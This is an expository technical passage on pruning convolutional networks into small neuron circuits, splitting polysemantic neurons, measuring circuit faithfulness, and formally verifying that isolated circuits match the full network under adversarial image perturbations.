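There are too many possible combinations of connections to try them all. For the AlexNet neuron mentioned earlier, there are about $4 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864. Even removing each kernel by itself and measuring the effect on 2,000 images would take nearly 26 million runs of the network. Gradients can be used to estimate all those effects with one forward and one backward pass per image, or 2,000 of each.

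### A score for each kernel

Suppose a kernel produces the value $a$ at some position, and we want to know what would happen to $f$ if that value were zero. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate:

$$f(a=0) \approx f(a) - a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

The estimated change is therefore $a$ times the gradient. The ActGrad score takes the size of this product at each of the $P$ positions where the kernel is applied, and averages:

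$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left| a_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_p} \right|$$

SNIP applies the same idea to the kernel's $N$ weights instead of its outputs:

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left| w_q\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_q} \right|$$

Both scores come from earlier work on compressing networks, where $f$ was the loss of the whole model. Hamblin and colleagues replaced the loss with the response of one neuron. They scored a kernel over many images by adding up its scores on each image.

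The two scores can differ for a kernel whose products cancel. The toy edge detector from earlier, with rows of (−1, 0, 1), outputs zero on a blank patch where every pixel is 0.5, so its ActGrad score is zero. SNIP scores each weight separately, before the products cancel, and gives the kernel a third of the gradient that reaches its output. Removing the kernel would change nothing on this image, which matches the ActGrad score. The SNIP score may also be useful for studying attacks, because a small change to the pixels would stop the cancellation.

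The baseline method scores each kernel by magnitude, the average absolute value of its weights. This score doesn't depend on the images or the neuron, except that kernels with no path to the neuron score zero.

### An example with three kernels

Suppose a target neuron $f$ takes input from two neurons, $g$ and $h$, in the layer below. For simplicity, each kernel is a single weight, and the value of $h$ is given as 0.5. Neuron $g$ receives an input of 1.0 through a weight of 3.0, so its value is 3.0. The weights from $g$ and $h$ to $f$ are 0.01 and 0.8, so the response of $f$ is 0.01 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.43.

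| Kernel | Weight | Its output | Gradient of $f$ | ActGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input to $g$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| $g$ to $f$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| $h$ to $f$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

If we can keep only one kernel, selecting by magnitude keeps the one with weight 3.0. That weight barely affects the target, and removing the connection from $g$ to $f$ eliminates even that effect, so the response falls to zero. ActGrad instead keeps the connection from $h$, which leaves a response of 0.40. SNIP gives the same scores here because each kernel has one weight and one position.

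A large weight into $g$ may matter for some other neuron, so weight size alone is a poor guide to what matters for this one.

### Pruning in rounds

ActGrad and SNIP estimate the effect of removing one kernel from an otherwise complete network. But circuit pruning removes thousands at once, and a kernel's importance can change when neighbouring kernels are removed. In the example, the two kernels on the path through $g$ have equal scores, but each is useless without the other.

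FORCE tries to correct for this by pruning a little, recomputing the SNIP scores in what remains, and pruning again. Once the connection from $g$ to $f$ is gone, no gradient reaches the kernel into $g$. Its score becomes zero, and it goes before any kernel that still contributes. Hamblin and colleagues used ten rounds. After round $t$ of $T$, the number of kernels left is

$$k_t = \exp\left(\frac{t}{T}\log K + \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\log m\right)$$

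where $m$ is the number at the start. This removes the same fraction each time. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13 in ten rounds means halving the circuit in every round.

Each round of pruning is designed to preserve the response of the circuit left by the previous round, which is already damaged, so the final circuit's response can drift away from the original neuron's.

### How closely the circuits matched

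Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. They added a second AlexNet, which they had trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero. This lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 56.6 per cent to 53.0. In each network they took 60 neurons, spread evenly from the third convolutional layer to the last, and scored the kernels on 2,000 random ImageNet images, two from each category. They then cut each circuit to 13 sizes, from 99 per cent of the relevant kernels down to 0.1 per cent, and computed the correlation between the circuit's activations and the original neuron's.

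The three gradient scores did about equally well and beat magnitude, even in the AlexNet trained to keep unneeded weights small. ActGrad did slightly better at some sizes. FORCE's extra rounds did not clearly help, so Hamblin and colleagues used ActGrad for the rest of their experiments.

Some neurons needed far more kernels than others. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. With half the kernels left, every circuit in the penalised version had a correlation above 0.99 with the original neuron. With fewer, some neurons quickly lost their original behaviour, while others kept it with only 0.1 per cent of the kernels.

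At the smallest sizes, many circuits had no path of kernels from the pixels to the neuron. In the penalised AlexNet, this was true of 6 per cent of circuits cut to 1 per cent, 30 per cent of those cut to 0.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of those cut to 0.1 per cent. Hamblin and colleagues gave these circuits a correlation of zero. Others still worked but contained dead ends, kernels that received no input or led nowhere, which could be removed without changing the response.

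The method also kept nearly all of the first layer's kernels in 20 circuits that were cut to a tenth of their kernels. This may be because the circuits need the first layer, or only because scores are higher there. Rescaling the scores within each layer to a common range left only 35 to 60 per cent of the first layer's kernels. The correlation improved for some neurons and worsened for others, so neither version is clearly right. If a circuit diagram shows many first-layer kernels, that may partly reflect how the scores were scaled.

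### From 12,864 kernels to 13

The 13-kernel circuit in AlexNet belongs to conv3:56, neuron 56 of the third convolutional layer. It keeps about one kernel in a thousand and still tracks the neuron's original activations closely. Most circuits in the penalised network no longer did so at that size, so this neuron is presumably an unusually simple case.

Thirteen kernels are few enough to show in one diagram without omissions, from the colour channels to the neuron. Each arrow represents a kernel. Its width shows the kernel's ActGrad score, and its colour shows the average sign of the kernel's weights. The feature visualisation beside each neuron is computed on the pruned circuit, so it illustrates only the operations in the diagram.

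The thickest arrows show that the neuron responds mainly to a magenta dot in the middle right of its receptive field. The feature visualisation from the complete network looks far more elaborate, and someone who had only that picture would probably guess that the neuron's function was complicated. The correlation supports the simpler reading for ordinary images, but it doesn't show whether the other 12,851 kernels contribute anything on unusual ones.

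After pruning removes every kernel into a neuron, the neuron's bias can still make it send a constant value to the next layer. Hamblin and colleagues removed such neurons from their diagrams, along with their biases. When they compared circuits with and without these biases, the difference mattered only when less than a tenth of the kernels remained. Even then it was usually small, and removing the biases sometimes improved the match.

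### Two categories in one neuron

Because the scores depend on images, the same neuron can have different circuits for different images. Hamblin and colleagues call these subcircuits and use them to study neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the penalised AlexNet, conv5:9, responds strongly to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Both may contain some visual pattern that people overlook, or the network may run two separate computations and add the results in one neuron.

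To find such neurons, Hamblin and colleagues collected the 300 image patches that activated each neuron most, then looked for neurons whose patches formed distinct groups in the rest of the layer's representation. For conv5:9, they computed one set of scores from the terrier patches and another from the metal patches. They extracted circuits from each set at 70 sizes, ranging from 50 to 0.5 per cent of the kernels.

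Correlation is a poor measure here because all the chosen patches produce similarly high activations. Hamblin and colleagues instead used the absolute difference between the original and pruned activations, divided by the average original activation. By this measure, each subcircuit preserved the response to its own category even when pruned to a small size, but lost the response to the other category sooner. If a hidden pattern common to both categories had caused the responses, they should have survived or failed together. The two subcircuits shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers.

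As a control, to check whether any two sets of images would give different subcircuits, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terriers and cylinders, divided them at random into two halves and repeated the extraction. The circuit from each half preserved the neuron's responses to the images in the other half, and the two circuits overlapped heavily throughout the network, so the earlier separation came from the categories. A second neuron, which responds to monkeys' faces and to written text, also had a different subcircuit for each category.

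### Arcs of a circle

A neuron can also split when all the images that activate it seem to show the same thing. AlexNet's conv4:53 responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues tested it with drawings of quarter-circle arcs that varied in radius and orientation, and most of them activated it. They then extracted a subcircuit using only one of the drawings that activated the neuron most.

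The subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes facing the same way, but no longer to arcs facing other ways. A subcircuit extracted for an arc at a different angle responded to arcs of all sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at the first. The two subcircuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels. So the neuron seems to detect circles by adding up the outputs of separate arc detectors, each of which tolerates a range of sizes. InceptionV1's circle detectors are similar in that they take input from curve detectors of every orientation, but here the evidence comes from running the parts separately.

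Two angles are not enough to show how many separate parts there are. If AlexNet has a continuous orientation feature like the one Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1, circuits for neighbouring angles might overlap gradually instead of forming separate parts.

Right-angled corners, unlike arcs, pushed the neuron's activation below zero. Hamblin and colleagues also extracted subcircuits for this suppression, and each still suppressed the response to corners of different sizes. A subcircuit for one corner also worked when that corner was rotated by 90 degrees. They suspect this is a by-product of convolution, since the rotation has the same effect as sliding one of the corner's edges along, and a line detector works wherever the line is.

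### Splitting a neuron without losing anything

A subcircuit approximates a neuron's response to some images, and the terrier part and the metal part may not together make up the original neuron. Later work has looked for a cleaner way to divide mixed neurons. *PURE* (2024) also assumes that each feature has its own circuit. It takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly and groups them by which earlier neurons contributed to the activation. It then treats each group as a "virtual" neuron, without changing the network.

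Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split neurons that respond to unrelated categories. One such neuron, in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They made two copies of it, removed from each the incoming weights that mattered mainly for the other category, and added a third neuron to subtract whatever the copies counted twice, so that the sum still equals the original activation. Across all the neurons they split this way, a copy's activation averaged 114 or 125 per cent of the original's on its own category and −9 or −21 per cent on the other. The method needs category labels to determine which weights to remove, and the researchers expect it to work better in late layers, so it isn't obviously suited to edges and curves.

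*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does not use the labels. For each of the images that activate a neuron most, it multiplies every incoming weight by that input's activation, which gives the input's exact contribution to the neuron's sum before the ReLU. It then clusters the images by their contributions and creates one subunit per cluster. If one cluster clearly depends on an input more than the others do, its subunit receives the entire weight. If several clusters do, their subunits share the weight, and if none stands out, all the subunits receive equal parts. With three subunits, a weight of 0.6 from a fur detector might go entirely to the dog subunit, while a weight of 0.3 from an input that no cluster especially depends on becomes three weights of 0.1.

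The subunits' weights and biases add up to the original ones, so the subunits together reproduce the original sum for every input, including an adversarial one. None of the subcircuits from pruning has this property. Even after splitting, an adversarial image could still activate the wrong subunit. Splitting also divides only one layer of connections, so everything below that layer stays as large as before. Splitting and pruning therefore solve different problems, and someone isolating an early-vision neuron that mixes two features might reasonably split it first and then prune.

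### Measuring effects and learning masks

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, directly measure the effect of removing a neuron instead of estimating it from a gradient. They start with a neuron that an image activates strongly, set it to zero and record how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer drops. They connect the two neurons if the drop is unusually large and if the images that most activate one also tend to activate the other. They then repeat the process from each newly connected neuron, moving forwards through the network.

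When Kwon and colleagues silenced the neurons in an image's circuits in ResNet-50, the average category score fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Silencing the same number of neurons at random lowered it only to 15.7, and silencing the same number outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.1. This is good evidence that the network needs those neurons, but it doesn't show whether they would be enough by themselves, which circuit pruning does test. Kwon and colleagues also discard every connection where silencing the earlier neuron makes the later one more active. That leaves out inhibition, which the work on curves and corners suggests is a large part of early vision.

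Another approach is to learn which parts to keep. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) attaches an adjustable gate to every channel of a convolutional network, freezes the weights and trains the gates to isolate the circuit for one category. Training the gates together can capture interactions between components, which scoring each kernel separately can't.

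Learned masks can also exploit a network's normalisation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) learned masks for a vision transformer, which rescales its activations at many points according to their overall size. When a mask removes most of the activations, the rescaling amplifies the few that remain, which can then compensate for the missing ones. Zhang had to limit this amplification to compare circuits fairly. InceptionV1's normalisation step might cause a similar problem in circuits pruned from that network, though nobody seems to have measured it.

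Zhang also tested the common expectation that a network with fewer weights has simpler circuits. When Zhang pruned 70 or 90 per cent of the transformer's weights and retrained it, the circuits for individual categories contained about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively. But they had slightly more components than the original network's circuits, which used 15 per cent of the total. So a circuit can have fewer weights without having fewer components to understand. The same caution may apply to the penalised version of AlexNet, where Hamblin and colleagues counted kernels.

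All of these methods need a target, such as a neuron or a category. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses no target and looks for subnetworks that are each active on only a few inputs. In one block of a small image classifier, it found some that recognised colours, backgrounds and animal faces, but many others were hard to interpret, and the reconstruction error was 23 per cent. Researchers already know which neurons to start from when studying edges and curves, so a target seems useful there.

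### One circuit for one decision

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) simplifies the image before the network. It trains a small second network to produce a mask that blacks out as much of one photograph as possible. The training penalises masks that leave large or scattered areas visible, and also penalises any change to the classifier's prediction or internal activations. A further penalty applies if the classifier's answer changes when random noise fills the blacked-out area.

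They then run the classifier on the masked image and rank the channels in each layer by energy, the square root of the sum of a channel's squared activations. They keep the top few, and score the connection from channel $s$ to channel $d$ as

$$w_{s\to d} = \|W_{d,s}\|_1 \, E_s$$

which is the sum of the kernel's absolute weights times the energy of the channel it reads. In the three-kernel example, this gives the weight of 3.0 the highest score, because both the weight and its input are large, even though the target hardly uses the result. Suhail and colleagues also propose a version that uses the gradient at the destination, which would reduce that score to 0.03.

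ResNet-18 made the same prediction for a photograph of an Entlebucher mountain dog when a mask left only about 5 per cent of the pixels, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. This suggests that the mask removes competing evidence as well as irrelevant background, so a circuit read from the masked image may differ from the one that handled the original photograph. Suhail and colleagues show their circuits as examples and don't report running the selected channels by themselves.

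The mask is the more useful idea for early vision because it could show which part of a receptive field a neuron used. The noise test is a weak guide to attacks because attackers look for the most damaging direction, and random noise rarely points that way.

### Excitation, inhibition and circuits that beat the original

Gradient scores can miss inhibition inside the circuit. Suppose a neuron in an intermediate layer receives +2 from one kernel and −5 from another. The sum is −3, so the ReLU outputs zero and no gradient passes back. Both kernels score zero on that image, but removing the negative one would make the neuron output 2. The negative kernel can still score on images where the neuron is active, but its score doesn't count the images where it keeps the neuron off. ActGrad and SNIP therefore probably undervalue inhibition, at least in the layers between the pixels and the target.

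Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, extended circuit pruning to AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. They replaced the full network's output for one category with the circuit's and measured how often the network then recognised that category. A typical circuit needed only 5 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the original score. As they removed connections, the score at first rose, typically peaking at 188 per cent of the original with about 13 per cent of the connections left. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the interference.

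A circuit that performs so much better than the full network is not a faithful copy of it. Researchers who isolate circuits to study weaknesses should be wary of such an improvement, because pruning may have removed one that the full network still has.

*Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) prunes positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. It also sets the amount of pruning in each layer by its effect on the loss. The resulting circuits use 6 per cent of AlexNet and are 2 per cent more accurate than the full network, a much smaller gap than before. Because the balancing and the layer-by-layer pruning were introduced together, the balancing may not account for all of the improvement.

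These circuits keep about 93 per cent of the weights in the first layer but only 5 per cent in the sixth. Most categories apparently need most of the early edge and colour detectors, whereas a neuron such as conv3:56 needs only a few. A circuit can be small in early vision if its target is an early neuron, but we shouldn't expect a handful of first-layer kernels to explain a whole category.

### What natural images can't reveal

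The pruning problem minimises the difference between the circuit's response and the neuron's, but the main test, correlation, is unaffected by scale or a constant shift. Because Hamblin and colleagues took the absolute value of the correlation, even a circuit whose response rose whenever the neuron's fell would have scored well. They argue that the original activations are easy to recover from a highly correlated circuit, which is true, but recovering them requires a correction that the circuit doesn't contain. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, found that pruning could shift a circuit's overall level of activation, and they had to refit one bias for each circuit.

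Such a shift matters for an attack because the next layer receives the activation itself, and a circuit whose output is too low may need a larger disturbance to cross the ReLU's threshold than the real neuron does. The ban on retraining makes a shift more likely, since the remaining weights can't adjust to replace what the removed ones contributed. Refitting one scale and one bias would be a sensible compromise, because two numbers can hardly add a new computation.

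The results may also depend on the choice of images. Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlation on the same 2,000 images they had used for the scores, whereas Andrade and Konkle tested their circuits on new ones. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few images with equivalent ones can also change which components are selected. The scores depend on details of the network too. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) altered models so that a circuit's attribution scores correlated at only about 0.6 with the old ones, though the output the circuit was meant to explain still worked as before. A high-scoring circuit is therefore a good account of a neuron, but it may not be the only one.

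Hamblin and colleagues tested early vision only lightly. Their main comparison left out the first two convolutional layers of every network because they wanted circuits with several levels. The Inception sample was spread across the whole network, so only a minority of the sampled neurons can have come from the first five layers.

None of these experiments scored kernels on attacked images. If a channel is inactive in all 2,000 photographs, every kernel that reads it scores zero under both ActGrad and SNIP, however large its weights. An attacker who activates that channel can change the full neuron's activation without changing the circuit's. The method accepts any images, so one could add attacked ones to the set. One could also extract one subcircuit from clean images and another from attacked versions of them, as with the terriers and cylinders, to see whether an attack works through the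 neuron's usual connections or through ones that photographs seldom use. This comparison would again need a random split of the mixed images as a control.

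## When does an isolated circuit still behave like the full network?

A pruned circuit can match a neuron on 2,000 photographs and still lack a connection that an attacker could use. To learn about attacks on the network from attacks on the circuit, we need the two to produce matching outputs on attacked images too, including images nobody has tried. For small networks, verification software can now prove that they do. Another recent method instead guarantees that changing a few of the example images would not reverse the decisions about which components belong in the circuit.

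### How a result about the circuit carries over

Let $f$ be a neuron at one position in the full network and $c$ its isolated circuit. An attacker starts from an image $x$ and may replace it with any image $z$ in an allowed region, such as all images whose pixel values differ from those of $x$ by at most 0.03. Suppose that $f$ and $c$ differ by at most $t$ everywhere in that region. Then

$$\big|[f(z)-f(x)]-[c(z)-c(x)]\big| = \big|[f(z)-c(z)]-[f(x)-c(x)]\big| \le 2t$$

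So any attack in the region shifts the neuron and the circuit by amounts that differ by at most $2t$. The bound is $2t$ because the circuit could be too high by $t$ on the original image and too low by $t$ on the attacked one.

If the strongest attack on the circuit raises its activation by $s$, the strongest attack on the neuron raises the neuron's activation by between $s-2t$ and $s+2t$. Suppose an attack raises a circuit's activation by 0.18, as the small pixel change did to the toy edge detector. With $t = 0.05$, the same attack raises the neuron's activation by between 0.08 and 0.28. With $t = 0.1$, it might not raise the neuron's activation at all. So $t$ has to be small compared with the effect of the attack, not just compared with the neuron's usual activation.

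The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A circuit whose output is always exactly 0.5 too low has $t = 0.5$, but every attack shifts its output by the same amount as the neuron's. Adding 0.5 to its bias reduces $t$ to zero. A circuit that returns half of every activation is worse, because every attack appears half as strong as it is, and correlation can't detect the error.

For a neuron that reads the pixels directly, we can calculate by hand how much its response to a pixel change can differ from its circuit's. Before the ReLU, the neuron and its circuit differ only by the contributions of the removed weights. If the absolute values of those weights add up to 0.5 and each pixel may change by up to 0.03, the resulting changes in the two pre-ReLU values differ by at most 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. With more layers, the calculation gets much harder because the removed weights also affect which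 later ReLUs are on.

The bound covers changes to the image, not changes to the weights. Repairing the circuit and copying the new weights into the network changes both $f$ and $c$, so their agreement has to be checked again.

### What an average over samples hides

Researchers usually report faithfulness as an average over a set of inputs. One common formula, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, is

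$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[m(C,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[m(M,x) - m(\emptyset,x)]}$$

where $m$ measures performance, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1, but so do some bad ones. If the full model gains 10 points on each of two images, and the circuit gains 2 on one and 18 on the other, the formula gives 20/20 = 1.

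Errors of this kind do cancel in practice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-studied circuit in the language model GPT-2. This circuit names the recipient when one of two people gives the other something. It matched the full model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences, and on a few its faithfulness score was in the tens of thousands of per cent.

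Even on ordinary inputs, a circuit can match the full model much less closely in the worst case than on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the same circuit and two others on a million pairs of inputs. Each pair consisted of a sentence for the circuit to complete and a second sentence that supplied the activations of everything outside the circuit. The paper measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predicted probabilities and the model's, which is zero when they are identical. For the recipient circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 on the worst pair. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. One of the other circuits, which completes a range of years with a later year, did much better, and its most likely answer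 matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

Random sampling can bound a high percentile of the divergence between the circuit and the full network, but no number of samples bounds the maximum, which is what an attacker looks for. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 random samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence, and that bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 31,236. An adversarial image may also be one that would almost never turn up in a random sample of photographs.

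### What to put in place of the missing parts

Whether a circuit agrees with the network also depends on the values that replace the removed components. Researchers can use zero, an average, the activation on a different input, or the constant that reduces the model's performance the least, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes.

Zero patching and mean patching delete different things. Suppose a removed channel has an average activation of 0.6 and feeds a neuron through a weight of −0.5, so that it lowers the neuron by 0.3 on average. Zero patching removes that effect, which leaves the neuron 0.3 too high on average. Mean patching keeps it as a constant, as if it were part of the bias. Miller and colleagues describe mean patching as deleting the information that varies across the inputs while preserving what stays constant.

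They illustrate the difference with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. One of its connections carries only each symbol's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero patching, but not when the replacement values come from another input. They conclude that the best circuit for a task is undefined until one specifies the patching method. In the GPT-2 example, the original method gave a score of 87 per cent, while other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 or below zero.

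Neither constant is obviously better under attack. If an attack raises the removed channel from 0.6 to 0.9, the real neuron falls by 0.15, and the circuit doesn't reproduce this drop whether the replacement value was 0 or 0.6. When the removed channel feeds the neuron directly, the choice of constant doesn't affect how much the attack shifts the circuit's neuron, at least before the ReLU. The choice does matter for channels further back, where the constant can determine whether a ReLU in between is on. These conclusions come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

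### Proving agreement over a whole region

Hadad and colleagues replace samples with proof. They call a circuit $C$ of a network $G$ input-robust if

$$\| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit and $\alpha$ is the fixed set of values that replaces it. This is the transfer condition from above, with $\delta$ in place of $t$.

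To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, so that both receive the same image. They then use a verifier called α,β-CROWN to test whether any allowed image makes the combined network's two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. Verifiers of this type enclose each ReLU between straight lines, which makes the largest possible output easy to bound. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

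Running the neuron and the circuit side by side matters because bounding each separately ignores how their outputs vary together. Suppose the neuron ranges from 1.62 to 1.98 over the region, and the circuit is always exactly 0.02 lower. From the two ranges alone, we could conclude only that they differ by at most 0.38, because the neuron might be at its highest when the circuit is at its lowest. A verifier that analyzes both together can get a tighter bound by using the fact that they rise and fall together.

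The search for a circuit is greedy. It starts with the full network and goes through the components one at a time, from the last layer back to the first, removing each one if the circuit would still be faithful without it. Hadad and colleagues ran this search in two ways, both with zero patching. In the sampling version, a circuit counted as faithful if it stayed within the tolerance on three clean images. In the certified version, the verifier had to prove that the circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the regions around those images.

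The tests used four small networks. Three are classifiers, for photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth computes a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional channels in the other three.

| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Tolerance | Size, sampled | Faithful throughout, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
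|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were faithful throughout the region, as the search guarantees. The sampled circuits each took about a third of a second or less. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier timed out.

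The comparison favors the certified version because the sampling method used only three clean images, which is a very weak test. Sampling would probably have done better if it had also tried attacked images. The results also depend on what counts as agreement. On MNIST, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed when they only had to preserve half of the top category's original lead over the runner-up, but only 6 per cent passed when all ten scores had to stay within 4.0 of the model's.

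In one CIFAR-10 example, a photograph of a bird, the certified circuit included a first-layer channel that the sampled circuit lacked. Most of the adversarial change lay below the bird, where this channel responded strongly and positively, while the three channels shared by both circuits gave negative or near-zero values. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the extra channel helped stabilise the circuit, but this is a single image, and they didn't test the explanation by removing the channel.

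### Agreement has a price, and it is not safety

The tolerances in these experiments are too loose to support strong conclusions about attacks. In the three classifiers, the tolerance applies to the score for the correct category, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. With a tolerance of 2.0, an attack could lower the model's score by 4.0 more than the circuit's. A change of 4.0 in the difference between two scores multiplies the odds between their categories by about 55. For traffic signs, an attack's effects on the model and the circuit could differ by as much as 10.0.

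Tighter tolerances require larger circuits. On MNIST, in a network of 34 neurons, the certified circuits had about 12 neurons on average at a tolerance of 3.0, 16 at 2.0 and 22 at 0.5. Circuits also have to be larger to cover a larger range of inputs. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average size rose from 16 to 29, and none of the sampled circuits remained faithful. At some point, the certified circuit includes practically the whole network, so isolating it is no longer useful.

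The word "robust" can also mislead, because an input-robust circuit agrees with the model even where the model is wrong. Certifying this agreement doesn't show that the model behaves correctly or make it any safer.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, encountered this distinction in language models. They used a verifier to bound the worst-case difference between a model layer and the sparse autoencoder that stands in for it. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder to make verification easier lowered the bound by about 90 per cent. Still, only two or three of the 20 features most active on a sentence could be proven to stay in the top 20 when synonyms replaced some of its words. They attributed this to the model itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21 per cent of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

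Their method would also suit the curve features that Gorton found in InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders. A bound on the reconstruction error would limit how much of an adversarial change the features could miss.

### Testing the values outside the circuit

Input-robustness fixes the values outside the circuit and varies the image. Hadad and colleagues also define the reverse, a patching-robust circuit, for which

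$$\| f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = h(z)) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

Here $h(z)$ is the set of the removed components' activations when the full network runs on $z$. The circuit still receives the clean image $x$. The test runs the full network on $z$ and copies the removed components' activations into a second copy of the network, which runs on $x$.

If a circuit passes, an attack acting through the removed components alone can move the output by at most $\delta$. Here, all the removed components process the attacked image while the rest of the network processes the clean one.

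| Dataset | Faithful, zero patching | Faithful, mean patching | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

Circuits found with mean patching, using averages from 100 training images, did no better overall than circuits found with zero patching. An average may be more realistic than zero, but it is still a single value, and the test allows a range of values.

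The CIFAR-10 circuits are hardly isolated, since they keep 66 of the 72 channels. Hadad and colleagues set the tolerance for them at 0.1, far tighter than in the earlier experiment. The CIFAR-10 result is also the least complete, because the verifier timed out on 31 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean patching, and the percentages exclude those circuits.

### How small is minimal?

A faithful circuit may still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. Its six components are

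$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six components with XOR. Equal pairs cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
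|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ shows how a one-at-a-time search can get stuck. Removing $v_2$ alone leaves $v_3$ with nothing to cancel it, and the output is wrong. Removing both leaves $v_1$, which is right. Early vision has a similar structure in its pairs of Gabor filters with opposite signs, although nobody seems to have measured how often such pairs trap a search. (For the quasi-minimal case, Hadad and colleagues use the first five components, but removing any one of those breaks the circuit, so that example is locally minimal too.)

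Stronger guarantees of minimality require more checks. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about $\log n$ checks. One greedy pass takes $n$ checks. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but it can take on the order of $n^2$ checks. Finding a circuit takes several minutes even in tiny networks, so computing time quickly becomes a problem.

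A single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition because $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from two allowed images is itself a possible set of activations. The last assumption may not hold in a real network.

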